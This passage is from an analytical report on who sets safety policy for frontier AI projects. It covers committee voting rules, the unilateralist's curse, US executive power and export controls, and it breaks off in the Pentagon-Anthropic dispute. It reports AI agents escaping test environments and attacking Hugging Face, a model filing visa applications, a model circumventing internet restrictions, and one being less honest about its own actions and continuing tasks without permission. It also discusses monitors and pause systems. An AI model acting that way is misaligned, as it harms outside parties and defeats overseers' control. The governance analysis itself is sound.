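# Who sets policy for a transformative AI project: executives, insiders and the stability of safety rules

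## What the project decides and who can decide it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change the economy, science or military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. An AI project is the organisation that trains such a system and uses it first. Its policy is the set of rules and decisions that determine what it builds, how it tests the result and who may use it. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The two terms overlap heavily, though a system that only automated scientific research could be transformative without being general.

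### Three forms of project

The leading American projects are private companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. A private company raises its own money and owns the models it trains, subject to its shareholders and the general law.

A company under state direction keeps its staff and property, but the government can tell it what to build, what to withhold or whom to supply. State direction differs from ordinary regulation in degree. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would move American companies some way towards state direction by giving a federal agency a conditional veto over the release of powerful models. The companies would still own and run everything. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give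 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to these models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine them, with a possible extension of 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead.

In a single state project, the government itself gathers the staff and computing power and runs the work. The best-known proposal came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object that a classified, military programme would lose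 the public's trust and intensify the race with China. They prefer the model of the Apollo moon programme, which was public and civilian. By their figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of US output a year, or some $100 billion today. A programme modelled on Apollo would spread funds and data over many institutions, so it would look more like a public patron of several projects than like one project.

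Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, weighs the effects of merging the Western projects into one and finds the direction of most of them uncertain. A single project would remove the race between Western firms, but might provoke China to speed up. It could have better security against theft, but would also be a more tempting target. The authors tentatively judge that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power. Two of their points bear on who decides. They expect every AGI project to work closely with the US government, but there is only one president, who would have closer ties to each project if there were fewer of them. And the checks inside a single project would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than pressure from competitors.

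### The decisions that bear on safety

Seven decisions matter most: starting a large training run, using the model internally, releasing it, pausing, granting access, choosing what the model is trained to obey, and telling outsiders what has happened. In the US, all seven are currently the company's to make. Company law puts a board of directors in charge of the business, and the board appoints the chief executive and leaves most decisions to management.

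The federal government's role rests largely on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining advanced models, and it expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing them.

A large training run commits the money and computing power, and it determines which capabilities will exist. The company decides when to start one. Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", but does not have to. The director of the NSA applies that label with the help of classified tests of the model's skill in cyberattack and defence.

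The government has even less of a role in internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. The order lets developers offer federal access for up to 30 days before they pass a model to other trusted partners, but that period never begins if the model stays inside the company. Such a model can still do harm outside. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic testing model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had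 breached its systems.

Public release gets the most federal attention. The company also makes this decision, and an unfavourable finding by government testers would not by itself stop a release. Management can pause by halting a training run or withdrawing a model, but the order gives no official the power to make it do either.

The state has a somewhat larger role in decisions about access, meaning who may use the model and in which version. The order provides for developers and officials to jointly choose which partners receive a covered model early, to help protect critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, so the company can decline.

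A less familiar decision is whom the model is trained to obey when the developer's wishes, a customer's wishes and the law conflict. Companies decide this themselves. The federal tests concern dangerous capabilities, and the nearest thing to a federal rule is the White House Accord, a voluntary pact. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that its signatories agreed to announce by the end of 2026 how they will monitor their models' alignment. This matters because a model secretly loyal to one person could help with an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power using AI in place of human supporters.

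The last decision is what to tell outsiders, and here the government has pressed hardest. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials under Trump, declared that reporting and repairing security incidents was "not optional" for AI companies, but, as Curi and colleagues point out, its statement specified no penalty. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, required large developers to report critical safety incidents and to publish a safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. But CNA describes companies disclosing breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

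### The Commerce Department's voluntary reviews

A small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, carries out much of the government's testing. Until the autumn of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

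A developer gives the centre a model before release, often with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what the underlying system can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. Sources cited in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) said the reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October.

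It is harder to say who is in charge. Curi describes the reviews as managed within Commerce, but the June order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in the lead and has them only consult Commerce. The centre's page under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns the centre the unclassified evaluations. Plausibly, the NSA sets the classified threshold while Commerce deals with the companies, but the document that might confirm this is secret. In *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, Wang (2026) reported that the White House declared the voluntary framework final on 3 August without disclosing its text, measures or starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September.

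The centre itself has little money and no permanent head, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry; others expect that being closer to the president would bring the centre money and standing. The White House did not answer specific questions, so the two former officials are the only sources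 for the new reporting line.

Work has continued. In October, Scale AI published a 600-question chemistry test it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. As of mid-November 2026, the reviews were still voluntary.

### Final authority and real influence

So far, "who decides" has meant who holds final authority, the recognised right to make a decision that nobody else in the organisation may reverse. Real influence is the power to determine what is decided, whoever signs off on it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called these formal and real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), and attributed the gap between them to differences in information.

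In their model, a superior has the right to choose among projects, some of which would be disastrous. She learns enough to judge them with probability E, and her subordinate does with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only he is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because a blind choice would be too dangerous and their interests at least partly agree. The subordinate therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e.

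Suppose only a company's chief executive may approve releases. She has time to master one file in five, while her head of deployment masters nine in ten. She decides on her own judgement in 20 per cent of cases. He in effect decides in another 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), although she signs every approval. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither knows enough and the release waits.

Closer supervision gives the subordinate less reason to study the files, because his superior overrules him more often, so e falls as E rises. The harm from leaving decisions to him depends on how closely his aims match hers.

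Information is only one source of influence, as two episodes from 2026 suggest. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May, but he postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. He signed a narrower version in June (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The callers had no authority over the text. In November, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia while its board reportedly prepared to remove him. The company reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The sequence of events does not prove that the calls or the lobbying changed the result, but in both cases a formal account of who decides would leave out people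 who tried to influence the decision.

### Accountability and the stability of rules

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. All of these parts are necessary. The October demand that companies disclose incidents calls for an explanation, but it does not specify what would happen to a company that stayed silent.

Policy stability is how hard it is to change a rule. It depends heavily on the number of veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a change. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a statute normally also requires both houses of Congress. The June order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company's safety framework is similarly unstable if management can rewrite it without outside consent.

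Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi that fixed rules built on today's knowledge could have unintended consequences. That is a reason to allow revision, but it doesn't settle how the rules should be revised. A policy change is erratic if it follows neither new evidence nor an announced procedure, though it can be hard to tell whether a particular change fits that description. In November, a month after the Force had insisted on disclosure, its officials recommended that agencies limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. (CNA's account of the same meeting mentions relief for operators of critical infrastructure.) The officials argued that older enforcement standards might deter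 firms from sharing information, but the meeting was closed, so outsiders cannot check what evidence they had.

### Why the question presses now

AI technology is advancing faster than the methods for checking it. Companies now deploy many models as agents, which carry out long series of steps without a human prompting each one. The AP report quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as saying that there is no standard process for testing how safely these agents act. Meanwhile, the people in charge make major decisions in days. Aghion and Tirole list urgency and overload among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, so haste can change who decides even when the rules stay the same.

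Mistakes take much longer to discover. Anthropic's model submitted its first visa application in May 2026; the company discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department in October. Those applications did no lasting damage, but other errors could be permanent. Nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it, and Forethought warns that an extreme concentration of power could let a small group take control permanently.

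### The possible deciders

The most visible candidate is the executive, the person who heads a project or government, such as a chief executive or a president. In a company, a board of directors, a trust with the right to appoint directors, or the staff whose skills the project needs may be able to restrain the executive. Insiders, such as advisers, senior officials, lobbyists and key employees, lack final authority but have enough access to shape decisions. Some of them represent firms that the policy is supposed to restrain, and capture occurs when they bend the policy towards those firms' interests. In a government, departments with different missions compete to write the rules, while Congress can legislate and the courts can hear challenges. A person or body with final authority over one of the seven decisions may have hardly any influence over another.

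## How the number of deciders changes the mistakes

Whoever decides whether to release a model can make the mistake of releasing an unsafe one or blocking a safe one. Adding deciders can make both mistakes less likely, or make one less likely and the other more likely, depending on how many must agree.

An unsafe release may cause an incident that somebody investigates, but blocking a safe model causes no incident, so the people who blocked it rarely learn that they were wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had been less honest with users about its own actions than its predecessor and had continued tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Nobody will find out what would have happened if OpenAI had released it.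 OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so the block delayed it and lost it some revenue but did not waste the underlying work.

### Any one or all

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising people who sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. In what they call a polyarchy, a project that one person rejects can still go to another, so it needs only one approval. In a hierarchy, each level passes on only the projects it approves, so a project needs everyone's approval.

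Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers judge independently and each approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. With two reviewers, a polyarchy, in which either can approve a release, releases 99 per cent of safe models and 36 per cent of unsafe ones. A hierarchy, in which both must approve, releases 81 per cent of safe models and 4 per cent of unsafe ones.

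Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to committees that can set the required number of approvals anywhere between one and all. If n reviewers each approve with probability p, and a release needs at least k approvals, the committee approves with probability

A(p) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. For a majority of three, this comes to 3p²(1 − p) + p³. An unsafe model therefore passes with probability 0.096 + 0.008, or 10.4 per cent.

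To choose between rules, one also needs to know how common unsafe models are and what each mistake costs. Let u be the share of models that are unsafe, H the cost of releasing an unsafe model and B the cost of blocking a safe one. The expected loss per model is

L = u × H × A(0.2) + (1 − u) × B × (1 − A(0.9))

The table assumes that 10 per cent of models are unsafe and that blocking a safe one costs 1.

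| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Expected loss if H = 100 | Expected loss if H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% | 2.09 | 0.11 |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 99.9% | 4.88 | 0.05 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% | 1.07 | 0.04 |
| All three | 0.8% | 72.9% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

A majority of three makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, and it is the best rule when the two mistakes are equally harmful. Unanimity blocks more than a quarter of safe models, but it has the lowest expected loss once an unsafe release is more than about 23 times as harmful as blocking a safe model. People who agree about the quality of the reviewers can therefore still want different voting rules, because they disagree about how bad a release could be. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the best rule requires more approvals when bad projects are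 more common or do more damage.

Adding vetoes doesn't always help. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned OpenAI not to proceed with a limited release of GPT-5.6 without sign-off from more agencies, after the company had already told senior officials about the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which draws on reporting by The Information. In the earlier example, with the loss from an unsafe release set at 100, a fourth reviewer with a veto would leave the expected loss roughly unchanged at 0.33, and a fifth would raise it to 0.37. Requiring approval from any four of the five would lower it to 0.14. This fits another of the 1988 results, that the best number of required approvals rises as members join the committee, but by less than the number who join. More reviewers are useful mainly if a release can go ahead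 despite an occasional mistaken no.

### The unilateralist's curse

A polyarchy can also arise without anyone designing it. If several organisations can each take the same step, and it takes only one to bring about the consequences, the most optimistic of them in effect decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and showed that it can occur without selfishness or recklessness. In their model, everyone wants to act only if the action benefits the common good, but each person estimates the benefit with random errors that average zero.

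Suppose the true value of the action, V, is negative, and let F be the distribution of the errors people make in estimating it. One person mistakenly sees a benefit with probability p = 1 − F(−V). If any one of N people can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a lone decider goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that someone goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four deciders and about 97 per cent with 20.

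One of their historical cases concerns the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. AI companies with similar models are in a comparable position when each decides alone whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The calculation above assumes that everybody means well, so commercial motives would add to the problem.

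Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is for the parties to pool their data and reasoning, though this may fail to produce agreement and is no use when the disputed action is itself to disclose information. Another is for each party to ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because one party's decision to act changes the outcome only in that case. Under this rule, in one version of the model, each party should act only if it estimates a benefit of at least 0.54 when there are two parties, or at least 1 when there are four, where 1 is the typical size of an error.

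A simpler remedy is for each party to keep its own opinion but leave the decision to a group procedure. In simulations with five parties, a majority vote did almost as well as someone who knew the true value. Scientists have managed something similar by consensus. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and the suspension held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled on safety guidelines. But a vote limited to those able to act, such as one among the leading AI companies, may favour action, since it leaves out people who chose not to acquire the ability because they thought it dangerous.

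A serious objection to this idea is that much of what now counts as progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and an online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on the concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful defiance may be easier to remember than the harmful kind, and that past societies may have had other pressures towards conformity that the curse usefully offset. Neither side has a systematic count of cases. The objection seems weaker for irreversible actions, because a few disasters could then outweigh many successes.

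### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The gains from a committee depend heavily on its members making different mistakes. If three reviewers all rely on the same misleading briefing, they amount to one reviewer, and an unsafe model passes 20 per cent of the time under any voting rule. Suppose instead that all three adopt the briefing's conclusion half the time and judge independently the other half, and that the briefing is as reliable as one reviewer. Requiring unanimity then lets through 10.4 per cent of unsafe models, compared with 0.8 per cent if they always judged independently. If an unsafe release counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss rises from 0.32 to 1.21, which removes half of the committee's improvement over a single reviewer.

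Researchers have measured this effect in AI systems that act as judges. That is relevant here because developers increasingly use models to check other models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They summarise a panel by the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

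effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The formula makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss on a different task: nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. The source of this dependence is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, whereas Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from one. Both studies found that accurate models tended to share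 more of their errors. Adding a judge from another developer may therefore help less than it appears to.

A more independent panel isn't always more accurate, though. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority of the three leading models. These figures also come from AI judges comparing answers, so we can't use them to estimate how strongly the errors of human officials or executives are correlated.

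Giving reviewers different evidence is one possible remedy. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models from within the company. Among them, Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged. Different methods should make it less likely that all four overlook the same flaw. But the four still depend on the company for models, data and records, and anything missing from that material could mislead them all.

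### Delay and strategic voting

A hierarchy saves work because higher levels never see a project that a lower level has rejected, but it also takes time because the reviews happen one after another. If each review takes two weeks, a model that needs three approvals waits six weeks, while a committee whose members work simultaneously could finish in two. Sah and Stiglitz point out that delay can reduce a project's value when there are competitors, as in a patent race.

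In the example, competition raises B, the loss from blocking a safe model. If the loss from an unsafe release is 100, the best rule changes from unanimity to a majority once B exceeds about 4.4. An executive who says that a rival will get there first is implicitly arguing that B is large. That may be true, particularly if the rival is less careful, but B falls if rivals slow down too. In September 2026, Altman accepted the drawbacks of going more slowly, writing that "pacing will be well worth this cost", as Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports. He was stating an intention for one company, and competition could still make it hard to carry out.

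Reviewers also may not vote according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) examines this problem in juries. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who thinks this through may conclude that the others must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict despite her own doubts. If many jurors reason like this, their votes become less reliable signs of what each of them saw. In the paper's model, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

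The same reasoning applies to a release. If one of the three reviewers finds a problem, the chance that the model is unsafe is 47 per cent, based on her finding alone. But her veto matters only if the other two approve, and if they voted honestly, their approval lowers the chance to 4 per cent. She would then do better to approve if releasing an unsafe model is 10 times as bad as blocking a safe one, but should still veto if it is 100 times as bad. The threshold is again about 23 times, so in this example honest voting makes sense exactly when unanimity is the best rule. This assumes that all three reviewers weigh the two mistakes in the same way.

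Sah and Stiglitz had been more optimistic about strategic members. They showed that following one's evidence is the best policy if each member approves good projects at least half the time and bad ones at most half the time. However, they compared this policy only with voting against the evidence, not with approving regardless of it, the option that causes trouble for juries.

People do behave strategically to some extent. In the laboratory experiments of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), with groups of three or six, many participants under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' final decisions differed from what the theory predicted. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the theory to cover jury discussion and mistrials. Both matter for AI projects, where reviewers can usually talk to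 one another and a failed vote can lead to more testing. A sensible precaution is to have reviewers write down their findings before they learn what their colleagues think.

### What happens when they don't agree

So far the vote has been about whether to start something, and nothing happened without enough approvals. The result changes completely if the activity is already under way and the vote is about whether to stop it.

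Take the same three reviewers and an unsafe training run. If all three must approve before it starts, it goes ahead 0.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose that the run has begun and all three must agree to stop it. Each reviewer recognises the danger with probability 0.8, so all three do so with probability 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent. The unsafe run continues in the other 48.8 per cent of cases, exactly as if any one of them could have approved it alone. The people are the same, and so is their judgement. In the first case each veto protects caution, and in the second it protects speed. (Veto players have the same effect on a safety rule already in force: they protect it whether it is strict or lax.)

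The default also determines what happens when reviewers are absent, undecided or still talking, which can matter a great deal when a model acts quickly. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their testing environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already understood, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. But it suggests that there would have been time to intervene, as long as getting consent didn't take up those 30 hours.

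OpenAI has since moved the default towards stopping. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Disagreement or silence therefore leads to a pause. In guidelines published in September, the company proposed automatically pausing the affected run after a priority alert, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

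Rules for starting have moved in the same direction. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* describes an earlier arrangement in which a committee of OpenAI's board could delay a release until the model met safety criteria. If the committee did nothing, the release could go ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) instead requires a safety review before a model may move from research to internal deployment, and again before public release. This default favours caution, but it is less clear who must consent, and therefore how many vetoes there are. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

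OpenAI also now prepares a safety case before certain large training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses this term for a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The burden of proof then falls on those who want to proceed, and missing evidence counts against them. But OpenAI says it is still working towards safety cases, and a weak argument would offer little protection even if everyone accepted it.

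The US government used both defaults within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. The Decoder reports that officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced that it planned to release Fable, a model with advanced cyber skills, but forced the company to take it offline after the launch. The June executive order gives them no such power, so the pressure presumably had some other basis. For GPT-5.6, they asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners and approved each customer's access individually. Relying on withdrawal after release gets useful models to users sooner, but it can't undo what users have done in the meantime.

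A default of stopping, where any one of the three reviewers could halt a run, would wrongly halt 27.1 per cent of safe runs. That may be acceptable if the halt is short and a wider group then decides whether to resume. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar combination for a state project, in which either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause and each new stage would require a safety case. OpenAI's system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Restarting takes longer. When one model got around the company's internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

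## A single executive with the final say

The simplest way to avoid the delays and deadlocks of a committee is to give one person final authority. Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for this in *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788), while Americans were debating whether to ratify their constitution. He argued that a single executive would act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than any group. Most of his reasons apply to an AI project, although he was defending a president who would share power with Congress and the courts, not one who would decide everything.

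The most obvious advantage of a single executive is speed. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, 30 hours passed between the alarm and the break-in, and an executive who needed nobody's consent could have used all of them to respond.

One person is also more likely to be consistent. Suppose three directors must choose between releasing a model to everyone, releasing it to selected partners and holding it back. The first director prefers them in that order. The second ranks partners only first, holding back second and full release last. The third ranks holding back first, full release second and partners only last. Majorities prefer full release to partners only, partners only to holding back, and holding back to full release. The outcome depends on the order of the votes, and the next meeting could overturn it even if no one has changed her mind. A single executive who knows what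 she wants doesn't have this problem.

Secrecy matters when a project finds a security flaw or suspects a theft, since each additional person who knows could leak it. But secrecy also excludes people who could find mistakes.

Hamilton also thought that shared power tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If a committee approves a disastrous release by two votes to one, each member can blame the others, but an executive who approved it alone cannot. This helps only if someone can dismiss or punish her.

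Unlike a chief executive, a president can also claim that voters chose him. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national security memorandum about AI describes a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter". This is a serious argument against letting company managers decide how a country uses a powerful technology. But a presidential election is one vote on hundreds of issues, and voters can't judge decisions that the government keeps secret. The US Constitution also bars a president from winning a third term, so a president in his second term doesn't have to win re-election.

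### Trump's version of the argument

President Trump made an unusually pure version of this case on 14 September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had been calling for regulation and a slower pace. He replied on his social network that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). According to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*, he argued that the federal government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that further restrictions could cause the US to lose its lead over China.

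His officials have explained some of the reasoning. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force said in October that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing, and that product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws already apply to AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. When the White House presented its accord with the industry on 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

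The argument about China concerns how fast to go, and it would apply equally if Congress were deciding. It supports leaving the decision to one person only if the race is so close that waiting for Congress would lose it. The argument from existing powers is more relevant, but criminal and liability laws mostly take effect after someone has been harmed. Kupor himself said the task force was looking for ways to check companies' safety claims independently, which suggests he doesn't think the present arrangements are complete.

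A more basic difficulty is that the argument depends on who is president. Someone who considers the current president strong and smart may not think so of the next one, who would inherit the same powers. Having a single decider also did not produce a steady policy. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interpreted two directives that Trump issued in June as a turn towards caution, after a first year in which he had given companies a relatively free hand. Three months later, Trump was dismissing calls for guardrails.

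### How a president can direct a private company

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It binds a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president power over the matter. In the leading case, from 1952, President Harry Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. An order to seize an AI company's computers without a statute behind it would meet the same objection.

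The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fulfil them ahead of other work. It is less clear whether he could use it to make a company build a different product, such as a model retrained to drop its restrictions. Commerce Department rules under the act let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, though no court has settled the point.

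Export controls can work much faster. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export even if that person is in the US. The government used this power against Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that a letter ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it concluded that it couldn't otherwise be sure of complying.

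The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's account of a decision against it, and outsiders can't compare it with the government's evidence. The order came from the Commerce Department, and customers regained access on 1 July, after about 18 days, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

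The courts play a smaller role here. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. If the directive rested on the 2018 act, Anthropic would have had few grounds to sue other than constitutional ones. The company said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

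The government can also use its purchasing power to influence what companies build, since it may choose its suppliers and set conditions on what it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against federal use of AI models with ideological biases, which gave suppliers a commercial reason to change their models. Some statutes also let officials exclude a supplier on security grounds. Those statutes limit the government's power over suppliers, as do requirements of fair procedure and the First Amendment, which forbids the government to punish people for their speech.

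Officials often simply ask a company to do what they want. Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reports that in spring 2026 they asked Anthropic to hold off on giving more organisations access to Mythos, an earlier model that could find software vulnerabilities by itself. A company may find such a request hard to refuse if the people making it can also cancel its contracts or block its exports.

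### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract dispute tested these powers most thoroughly. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts both sides accepted. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

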